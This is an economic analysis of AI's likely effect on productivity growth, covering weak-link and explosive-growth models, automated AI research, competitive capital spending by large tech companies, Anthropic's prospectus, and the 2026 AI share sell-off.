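Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get ten times as much:

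| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can help with | 20% | 60% | × 3 |
| Share of it where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | × 2.2 |
| Labour costs saved | 27% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 57% | 57% | None |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | × 9.7 |

The first input makes the most difference. The 20% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could make much faster, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP. Aghion and Bunel treat the two shares as similar, which is reasonable only if the affected tasks aren't concentrated in a few industries.

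The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image, which used prices from the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, about half of the tasks become profitable to automate within ten years, and if they fall by 50% a year, about 80% do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year, or by 92%. This is good evidence that 23% is too low. But even with a cheap model, automating a task can be expensive if a company still has to pay people to check the results and rebuild its systems.

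The evidence on cost savings is less favourable to the optimists. In the three experiments that Aghion and Bunel use, AI made programmers 56% more productive and analysts 40% more productive. Customer-service agents gained 14% in the first month and about 25% later. Acemoglu leaves out the programmers, whose task he considers too narrow, and averages the analysts' 40% and the agents' 14% to get 27%. More recent studies found a similar gain for customer-service agents but little or none for some experts, so 40% may be too high for the average worker.

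Newer estimates of the yearly TFP gain mostly fall between 0.2 and 1 point. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* put it at 0.25 to 0.6 points in 2024. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the gains separately for 65 American industries and got up to 0.9 points. Anthropic used the same formula with data on how people use Claude and got a higher estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026).

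No plausible inputs to this formula produce ten points. If AI could help with all work, were always profitable to use and cut labour costs by 40%, TFP would rise by 23% over ten years, or about two points a year. Anyone who forecasts much more than that must expect AI to replace workers almost entirely, or to have effects the formula leaves out, such as new products or faster research.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that research is the most important omission, and that making research more reliant on computing power could by itself double productivity growth. In a 2023 estimate, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that these workers produce 60% of the economy's value, for a gain of 18% over ten years. They then added one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation, which gives an idea of how much research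 matters. Cunningham lists the combined effect as 2.8 percentage points a year.

### Weak links

Tasks that AI can't do may limit the value of the tasks it can do. A clinic might have two doctors, one who diagnoses patients and one who treats them. Each sees one patient an hour, and every patient needs both. If AI made diagnosis instant and free and the first doctor went home, the clinic would still treat only one patient an hour. If she started treating patients too, it would treat two. After that, even making the AI a thousand times better at diagnosis wouldn't let the clinic treat more patients, because treatment would be the bottleneck.

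The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to these weak links.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the clinic it is zero, since no amount of diagnosis can replace treatment. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can make total output unlimited. For values in between, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens when AI does a share s of the economy's work for free and the rest of the economy stays the same. Output rises by a factor of

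(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The paper sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make the United States only about 1% richer, because software is about 2% of its GDP. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, is about a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by about 19% (the paper's draft prints 18%).

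This calculation assumes that nobody moves from the automated tasks to the others, as in the clinic whose first doctor goes home. If displaced workers and equipment can move, and are just as useful in their new tasks, the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ) and the gain from free cognitive work rises from 19% to 78%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that inputs can move this way. In its example, AI does 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold.

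| σ | Free software | Free cognitive work, nobody moves | Free cognitive work, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. AI's capacity would also be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times as much work as people put into each task today, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold.

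History is the best evidence for weak links. Jones points out, in an article that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises, that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Growth stayed near that rate even though an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But all of those technologies left most tasks to people, so this history doesn't rule out a boom once machines can do nearly everything.

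No one has a good measurement of σ for an economy with very capable AI. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 study that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, and a review that Erdil and Besiroglu use gives 0.45 to 0.87. Both are above 0.3, which would make the gains larger, but substituting machines for workers isn't the same as substituting one task for another.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". When they halve ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly automation happened, the rate at which machines have outpaced people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so this part of the evidence is fragile.

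In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Economic growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but it reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% above their old trend. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth nears 10% by 2040 and keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite before 2060, at which point the model breaks down. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, however, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

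A growth forecast depends on both how strong the weak links are and when they disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may slow AI's benefits while bringing its risks forward. Most of an economy's links need to improve before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at writing software might do little for GDP and still help someone hack the financial system.

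### When growth feeds on itself

In today's economy, companies can use their profits to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine is less useful than the last, and growth eventually steadies. AI that can replace workers would remove this limit. More output would pay for more chips, robots and research, which would produce still more output.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on what happens when the economy doubles everything that money can buy. Let β measure the direct effect, so that doubling these inputs multiplies output by 2^β. Research adds a further gain. Erdil and Besiroglu take from a 2020 study the estimate that doubling research spending eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Growth then accelerates if

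β + 0.32 > 1

If money can buy machines but not workers, and β is one third, doubling machines and research multiplies output by only 1.57. That isn't enough to pay for another doubling, so the feedback loop fades. If AI can do people's work and β is 0.9, the same doubling multiplies output by 2.33. Each round then pays for a larger one, and growth keeps speeding up. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" once it passes 30% a year.

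They also show that growth could become explosive without any new inventions, because the economy can make more AI workers. If an AI that replaces one person costs $15,000 in computing hardware and electricity, growth exceeds 30% when the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, a normal rate for a Western country. But the $15,000 figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the AI costs $150,000, and no possible savings rate is high enough. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years when they wrote, and at that rate closing the gap would take about eight years. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies.

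In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. An AI that only designs better AI may therefore raise GDP much less than one that can also run factories.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, quantifies a feedback loop between AI investment and economic growth. Spending on chips and AI research increases the amount of computing power and how much it can achieve, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. Automation then raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. The model includes weak links, delays in building new capacity and limits on energy. Even so, Cunningham quotes one result in which growth passes 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and another in which growth is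 12% when AI does 40%.

*GATE*'s numbers are so high partly because an ideal planner makes all the investment decisions and, in the basic version, knows how AI will turn out. Cunningham reports that this planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, less than 3% of that. Real investors don't know whether the boom will come, so the prospect of future output raises present spending much less than it does in the model. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which would slow AI down, and technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

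### AI that does AI research

The fastest part of the loop could be inside the AI companies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from a standard growth model and replaces human researchers with AI. The amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a discovery that doubles efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If computing power stays the same,

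growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(a − b)

The parameter a measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If a exceeds b by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 15% faster, and growth explodes. If a is 0.2 less than b, each doubling makes progress 13% slower. Ord notes that in his model AI only becomes cheaper to run. If it also became more intelligent, progress could be faster still.

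*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that continued acceleration requires gains in both efficiency and capability. Greater efficiency keeps the number of AI researchers growing, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. Greater capability lets them take over more of the work, which keeps the tasks that only people can do from becoming the bottleneck.

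AI research has weak links of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and computing power. Companies need computing power to run experiments, train new models and run the AI researchers. A company with a million AI researchers may gain little from them if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are much more optimistic about getting past such limits. In their model, progress in one field helps others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth explodes within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in their model if automation spreads quickly enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another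 loop, in which a larger economy produces more data and the data lets companies automate more work. More data or more capital alone gives only limited growth, but together they can produce explosive growth.

The evidence from 2026 supports this argument more for AI itself than for the economy. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress, and Amodei believes AI has begun to speed up its own development. This fits the first stage of an explosion, but it also fits a burst of progress that slows as ideas become harder to find, because a year or two of faster progress doesn't show whether a is larger than b. Productivity in the wider economy hasn't clearly accelerated.

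### What could stop the explosion

Land, energy and raw materials are the most obvious limits because money can't always buy more of them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, so inputs that can't grow may account for almost a third of production. But this assumes that their share stays constant. If energy is a weak link, its share of costs will grow as everything else gets cheaper, and β will fall until growth slows. This could happen after the economy has doubled or grown a hundredfold, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow.

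Governments could also prevent explosive growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They compare such restrictions to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out.

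However, regulation can slow growth without stopping AI everywhere. A law that requires a doctor to approve every AI prescription deliberately creates a weak link, possibly for good reasons. Cunningham summarises a 2025 study in which IMF economists estimated that Europe's existing rules on jobs, AI safety and privacy could reduce the productivity gains from AI by more than 30%. This assumes the rules would halve AI's usefulness wherever they apply.

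Demand could also limit growth, because AI workers don't buy anything for themselves and people would have to consume far more than they do today. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times over. People may still want human nurses, teachers and athletes, even if machines could do those jobs. If such services make up 5% of the economy and AI does everything else for free, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody changes jobs and about 72-fold if everyone moves into those services (assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between those services and everything else). Demand for human work would therefore limit a boom, but the boom could still be the largest in history.

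Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about one in two by the end of this century. They warn against confidence in that number because it comes from applying economic models to conditions nobody has observed. It is also a much weaker claim than a forecast of explosive growth in the 2030s, since it covers the whole century.

### Why the gains may come late

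Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Electricity is the standard example. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories drove all their machines from one long rotating shaft, so the machines had to stand in rows beside it. Replacing the steam engine or water wheel with an electric motor changed little. Productivity took off only in the 1910s, when small motors let companies put each machine where it was most useful and build assembly lines. The process took about thirty years.

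Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if its boom resembles the one electricity brought to Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it resembles the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Both booms ended once most companies had adopted the technology.

Growth forecasts depend heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The OECD's estimates more than triple between slow and fast adoption, even when AI's abilities stay the same. Goldman Sachs's forecast assumes that a productivity boom starts when about half of businesses have adopted a new technology, typically 20 years after the breakthrough. Only about a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December 2026, so the lack of a boom so far is consistent with this rule of thumb. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's contribution to growth will peak in 2032,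 at 0.2 percentage points a year.

AI may spread faster than electricity did because companies can get it over the internet, and a sufficiently capable AI could help them reorganise. But it can't remove every delay, since hospitals still have to test new treatments on patients and factories still have to wait for robots.

Statistics can add to the lag. BNP Paribas expects AI to follow a "J curve", in which the benefits appear only after a delay. Suppose a company with 100 employees produces 100 units a year, and five employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The company has gained a better way of working, but official statistics mostly don't count this as an investment. If output rises to 110 the following year, measured productivity jumps by almost 16%. The economist Jonathan Haskel has tried to count more of these hidden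 investments. His central estimate is that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*.

GDP also misses benefits that people don't pay for. If AI helps researchers develop a drug that cures a disease, GDP includes spending on the drug but not the value of the extra years of life. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's benefits to health could matter more than its effect on economic output.

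These gaps could hide a modest boom but hardly an explosive one. If output were really growing by 12% a year while the statistics showed 2%, the economy would be more than twice its recorded size within eight years. People would notice that in their homes, shops and electricity use.

The speed of change can matter as much as its size. If free cognitive work raises output by 78%, it adds about 12 percentage points to annual growth when the change takes five years, but only about 2 when it takes thirty.

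The table below starts with Acemoglu's forecast and changes one assumption in each row while keeping the earlier changes. From the fifth row on, it uses the weak-link formula with σ at 0.3 and lets displaced workers move to other tasks.

| Assumption changed | Total gain in output | Points per year if it takes 10 years | Points per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu's inputs) | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
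| AI can help with 60% of work instead of 20% | 2.1% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| AI is profitable in 50% of those cases instead of 23% | 4.6% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| AI saves 40% of labour costs instead of 27% | 6.8% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| AI does this work, about 17% of the economy, for free | 31% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| AI does all cognitive work, a third of the economy, for free | 78% | 6 | 1.9 |
| AI and robots do 95% of all work for free | 72-fold | 53 | 15 |
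| AI and robots do all work, including research | No limit in the model | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

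## How competition turns growth expectations into spending

A company may invest in AI because it expects AI to enlarge the economy and bring it new customers, or because it expects a rival to take its existing customers if it doesn't invest. The second motive can justify heavy spending even if the company believes none of the high growth forecasts. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, since both lead a company to buy chips and build data centres. The difference matters to investors because a company that spends only to keep up with a rival may end up with nothing new to sell.

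### A contest with no growth

Suppose several companies compete for a market whose profits are worth 100 and will never grow. As in the patent-race models, each company's chance of winning equals its share of everything the companies spend, and nobody gets its spending back. If one company spends x and all of them together spend X, it can expect to earn

V × x / X − x

where V is the value of the prize. The company keeps spending until another dollar improves its chances by less than a dollar's worth. With n equally capable companies, each stops at

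V × (n − 1) / n²

| Companies | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

A single owner would keep the full prize of 100 without spending anything. Five competitors together spend 80 trying to win it, so most of its value goes to the companies that sell them chips and buildings. None of the five would gain by cutting its spending alone. If one cut its spending from 16 to 8 while the others stayed at 16, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to 11%, and its expected gain after spending would fall from 4 to 3.1.

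Now suppose that spending also enlarges the market, with each dollar adding g dollars to the prize. Each company then spends

V × (n − 1) / (n² × (1 − g))

If g is 0.5, spending doubles. The five companies spend 160, the prize grows to 180, and they keep 20 between them, as before. A single owner would still spend nothing, because each dollar spent would add only 50 cents to the prize. If g is above 1, even a single owner would invest, and competitors would keep investing until extra spending grew the market less.

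So growth raises companies' spending without raising their profits, at least as long as g is below 1. Customers may still benefit, since the model leaves out what they gain from better and cheaper AI. The model also exaggerates the pressure to spend by assuming that losers get nothing. If Furman is right that AI isn't a winner-take-most market, the prize for beating a rival is smaller than the whole market, and companies should spend less than the model predicts.

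In July 2026, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), applied a similar idea to the current boom. According to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, companies in his "dynamic contest" compete for a "few dominant positions" and commit too much money, which leaves the industry vulnerable if revenue is lower than expected. He concluded that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. Nobody goes bankrupt in the simple contest above because the companies know the size of the prize in advance, but real companies have to guess it and often borrow based on that guess.

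### Why executives say they would rather spend too much

On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, said the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He argued that Google could always find another use for spare capacity. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that it would be worse to be out of position when superintelligence arrived.

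Pichai's argument is much stronger for buildings than for chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's statement that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Servers that stand idle for two years lose a third of their useful life. The remaining 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

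Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, gave a similar reason for investing early at a conference in October: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). She also said Alphabet was "capacity constrained", meaning customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He admitted that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but said "that's not the world that we live in".

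Porat and Jassy mostly talk about growing demand, while Zuckerberg talks about competitive position. But a company that turns customers away also loses them to rivals, so a shortage of capacity is a reason to build under either motive. The two motives would be easier to distinguish if rivals stopped building, because demand would then be a reason to build more and fear of losing position would be a reason to build less.

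### Anthropic's bet

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the fullest account of this kind of pressure in its prospectus, the document a company issues to investors before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the market for computing power is "intensely competitive". Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own stakes in it, use its models and sell rival ones. Anthropic warned that they could put their own needs first.

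Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to automate AI research. By his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, which is a clear statement of the competitive motive. But companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the warnings there are a poor guide to how likely Anthropic thinks each danger is.

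The commitments are better evidence, because Anthropic will have to pay for many of them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the total at about $895 billion in the version that Anthropic filed on 2 November. That is 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when it took in $17 billion. About $214 billion of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. Earlier press reports gave totals from $475 billion to $750 billion, depending on what they counted.

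Anthropic has promised to spend much more on compute than its customers have promised to spend with it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can leave with little or no notice, and that in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of business under contract that it had yet to deliver. Anthropic wrote that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," but it also expects its growth rate to decline.

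The payments are spread over many years, though, with some agreements lasting up to 20. About $70 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027, close to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A sudden loss of customers would hurt the company badly, but it wouldn't run out of money immediately.

The third quarter also shows that reserving too little computing power can be expensive. Anthropic needed more than it had arranged, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. Its computing costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. (It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations.) This supports executives' fear of underinvesting, though the evidence comes from one fast-growing company in one quarter.

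### How much the largest companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and chips. The four largest spenders have almost tripled theirs in two years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
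| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 251 | 412 | 720–740 |

(Billions of dollars, for calendar years. Microsoft's figures include leased equipment.)

In January, the companies planned to spend a combined total of a little over $640 billion in 2026. That total rose during the year even as investors became more nervous. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter.

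The companies have mostly not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, unless somebody manages to slow AI development.

### Who pays for it

The big technology companies could once pay for all this from their own profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from their business after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so they had to draw on savings or raise money.

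Alphabet's long-term debt more than quadrupled to about $98 billion in the year to June (Shontell, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, 2026). By early June, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). AI developers also compete for investors' money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public as a battle over who can pay for the most computing power.

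Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as ordinary debt. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Other investors put up most of the money, but Meta will have to pay rent on the buildings for years, starting in 2028 and 2029. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS publication, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" and warns that they tie the technology companies more closely to private lenders and insurers. Shontell reports that private loans to AI-related companies have passed $200 billion by some estimates, with many going to neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

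Suppliers also finance their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for AI. The BIS is concerned that companies often disclose little about these circular deals and that borrowers could pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). Such deals can still be sensible, since a supplier may know better than a bank whether a developer will succeed. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses both a customer and an investment.

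### What one year's spending has to earn

AI revenue is growing quickly. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. But cloud revenue also includes ordinary data storage, and some of it comes from AI developers that the cloud companies have invested in. Adding Anthropic's revenue to Google's would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays Google part of what it receives from customers.

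It is easier to calculate how much revenue the companies need. Take the $730 billion in the middle of the 2026 guidance, and suppose all of it is for AI. Let 65% go on equipment that lasts six years and 35% on buildings that last 20. To repay an amount K in equal yearly sums over T years, with a return of r on the money still outstanding, the owner needs

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 10% return, this comes to $109 billion a year for the equipment and $30 billion for the buildings. If half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need twice the combined $139 billion, or about $280 billion of extra revenue a year, for the six years until the equipment has to be replaced.

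| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $280 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $440 billion |
| Investors accept a 5% return | $230 billion |
| Running costs take 30% of revenue | $200 billion |

The chips' useful life matters most in this table. It depends partly on the race, because an old chip loses value faster when rivals buy better ones.

Each further year of spending raises the revenue the companies need. If they spend $730 billion a year for six years, they will need about $1.7 trillion of extra revenue a year by the end, or about 5% of current American GDP. At least one executive is thinking on this scale. Jassy said Amazon's cloud business could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years.

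AI companies could earn their $1.7 trillion without an economic boom. Suppose a company replaces $100 of work with $90 of AI. The AI companies get $90 of revenue, but the economy gains only the $10 saved, provided the displaced workers find equally useful jobs. At that ratio, $1.7 trillion of revenue would add only about 0.6% to American output, slightly less than the total gain Acemoglu expects over ten years. An investor can therefore accept the most cautious growth forecast in the literature and still expect the data centres to pay for themselves, as long as AI takes over a great deal of work.

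### Growth expectations in share prices and interest rates

High share prices are often cited as proof that investors expect AI to transform the economy. The standard formula for the value of a share is

price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth of the payout)

A share that pays $3 next year, with a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5% a year, is worth $100. If expected growth rises to 6%, the price rises to $150. But the growth that matters here is in one company's profits, which can rise because the economy grows or because the company takes business from others. Nvidia's shares, for example, would also be valuable if its customers were competing with each other and the economy wasn't growing at all.

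Faster growth across the economy could even leave share prices unchanged, because it tends to raise interest rates. If the required return goes up to 9% along with the one-point rise in growth, the share is worth $100 again.

Interest rates are a more direct test. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed it in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

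real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer soon, or if they expect everyone to die soon. So expecting either a wonderful or a disastrous AI future should raise real interest rates. γ measures how strongly people react to expected growth. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and the risk of extinction is zero, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11%.

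Real rates on 30-year American bonds were around 1.5% when the three economists wrote. They concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades. They supported the theory with data from many countries, which showed that real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Long-term real rates rose to about 2.5% in 2025, still far below 11%.

The test is good at ruling out that investors are nearly certain of a boom, but weak at detecting whether they see a modest chance of one. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will immediately jump to 10% and stay there. With the numbers above, this raises the real rate on a ten-year bond by only about 0.6 percentage points, an increase that heavy government borrowing could easily cause too.

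People may also behave differently from what the formula implies. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs could save more, which would push rates down. If most of the extra income goes to a few owners, everyone else has little reason to save less. Someone who expects extinction has little to gain from betting on it, since they would have no time to enjoy the winnings. Markets may therefore be slow to reflect such beliefs, even when well-informed people hold them.

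In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors either lowered their growth expectations or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. That is an odd response to an impressive new AI model, although investors may have expected something even better. The study covers only two years of releases, so other news could also have moved the market.

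American interest rates rose again in late summer 2026. Expensive oil can raise rates through inflation, and data centre companies are borrowing heavily, so the rise doesn't show that investors have started to expect a boom. These rates are at least compatible with the 2.5% growth that experts forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Larry Swedroe, discussing that survey in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, suggests that share prices may not yet fully reflect AI's productivity gains, especially for companies that adopt it early.

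### The fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October 2026. On 29 October, Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, in its worst day ever. Its cloud business was booming, but total revenue and profit missed analysts' forecasts, and search growth had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter. Chittum cites fears that AI was "cannibalizing" search. Amazon fell about 7% after its own results, while Microsoft rose about 4%.

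The largest fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell by 5.5% (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026), and the S&P 500, a broader index, fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

| Type of company | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | AMD −17%, Nvidia −9% |
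| Neoclouds | Nebius −15%, CoreWeave −10% |
| Electricity and equipment | GE Vernova −7.4%, Constellation Energy −2.5% |
| Largest cloud companies | Microsoft −3.6%, Amazon −2.2%, Alphabet −2.2% |

The Straits Times reports that an index of chip shares fell 12% that day, to its lowest level in more than six months. The Nasdaq had its largest one-day fall since April 2025, which left it almost 12% below its October record.

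Investors gave several reasons for the falls, and the order in which shares fell helps to weigh them. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that voters had considered 41 local measures to slow data centre construction and passed most of them. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028. On 4 November, the day after the vote, shares in the power company Vistra fell by 14% and those in the equipment maker Vertiv by 13%. Shares in some of the biggest technology companies, which pay for the construction, rose.

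The contest model could explain this. If a law limited two companies to spending 10 each on the prize of 100, they would still have equal chances of winning, but each could expect to keep 40 instead of 25. Their suppliers would get 20 instead of 50. A limit on building for everyone can therefore help the builders and hurt their suppliers. This explanation fits 4 November well. It fits 5 November less well because the large cloud companies also fell that day, though by much less than their suppliers.

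In October, Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies predicted that the AI boom would most likely lead to massive "capital destruction" in the United States, because cheap Chinese open-weight models would turn AI into a commodity. Porat replied that it was "illogical" to say a company with more demand than it could serve couldn't earn a return. Her reply isn't convincing by itself, because Wood's argument is about a later stage. Customers may want a great deal of AI at today's prices, but once every competitor has finished building, the shortage could end and prices could fall.

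Financing worries were strongest about the neoclouds. CoreWeave and Nebius had both lost at least half their value since 6 October. On 5 November, the cost of insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt reached a record of about $12.70 a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, although sellers also charge for taking the risk. Elon Musk had written in late October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose only business was AI data centres. His company SpaceX also rents out computing power, so he would gain if the neoclouds failed.

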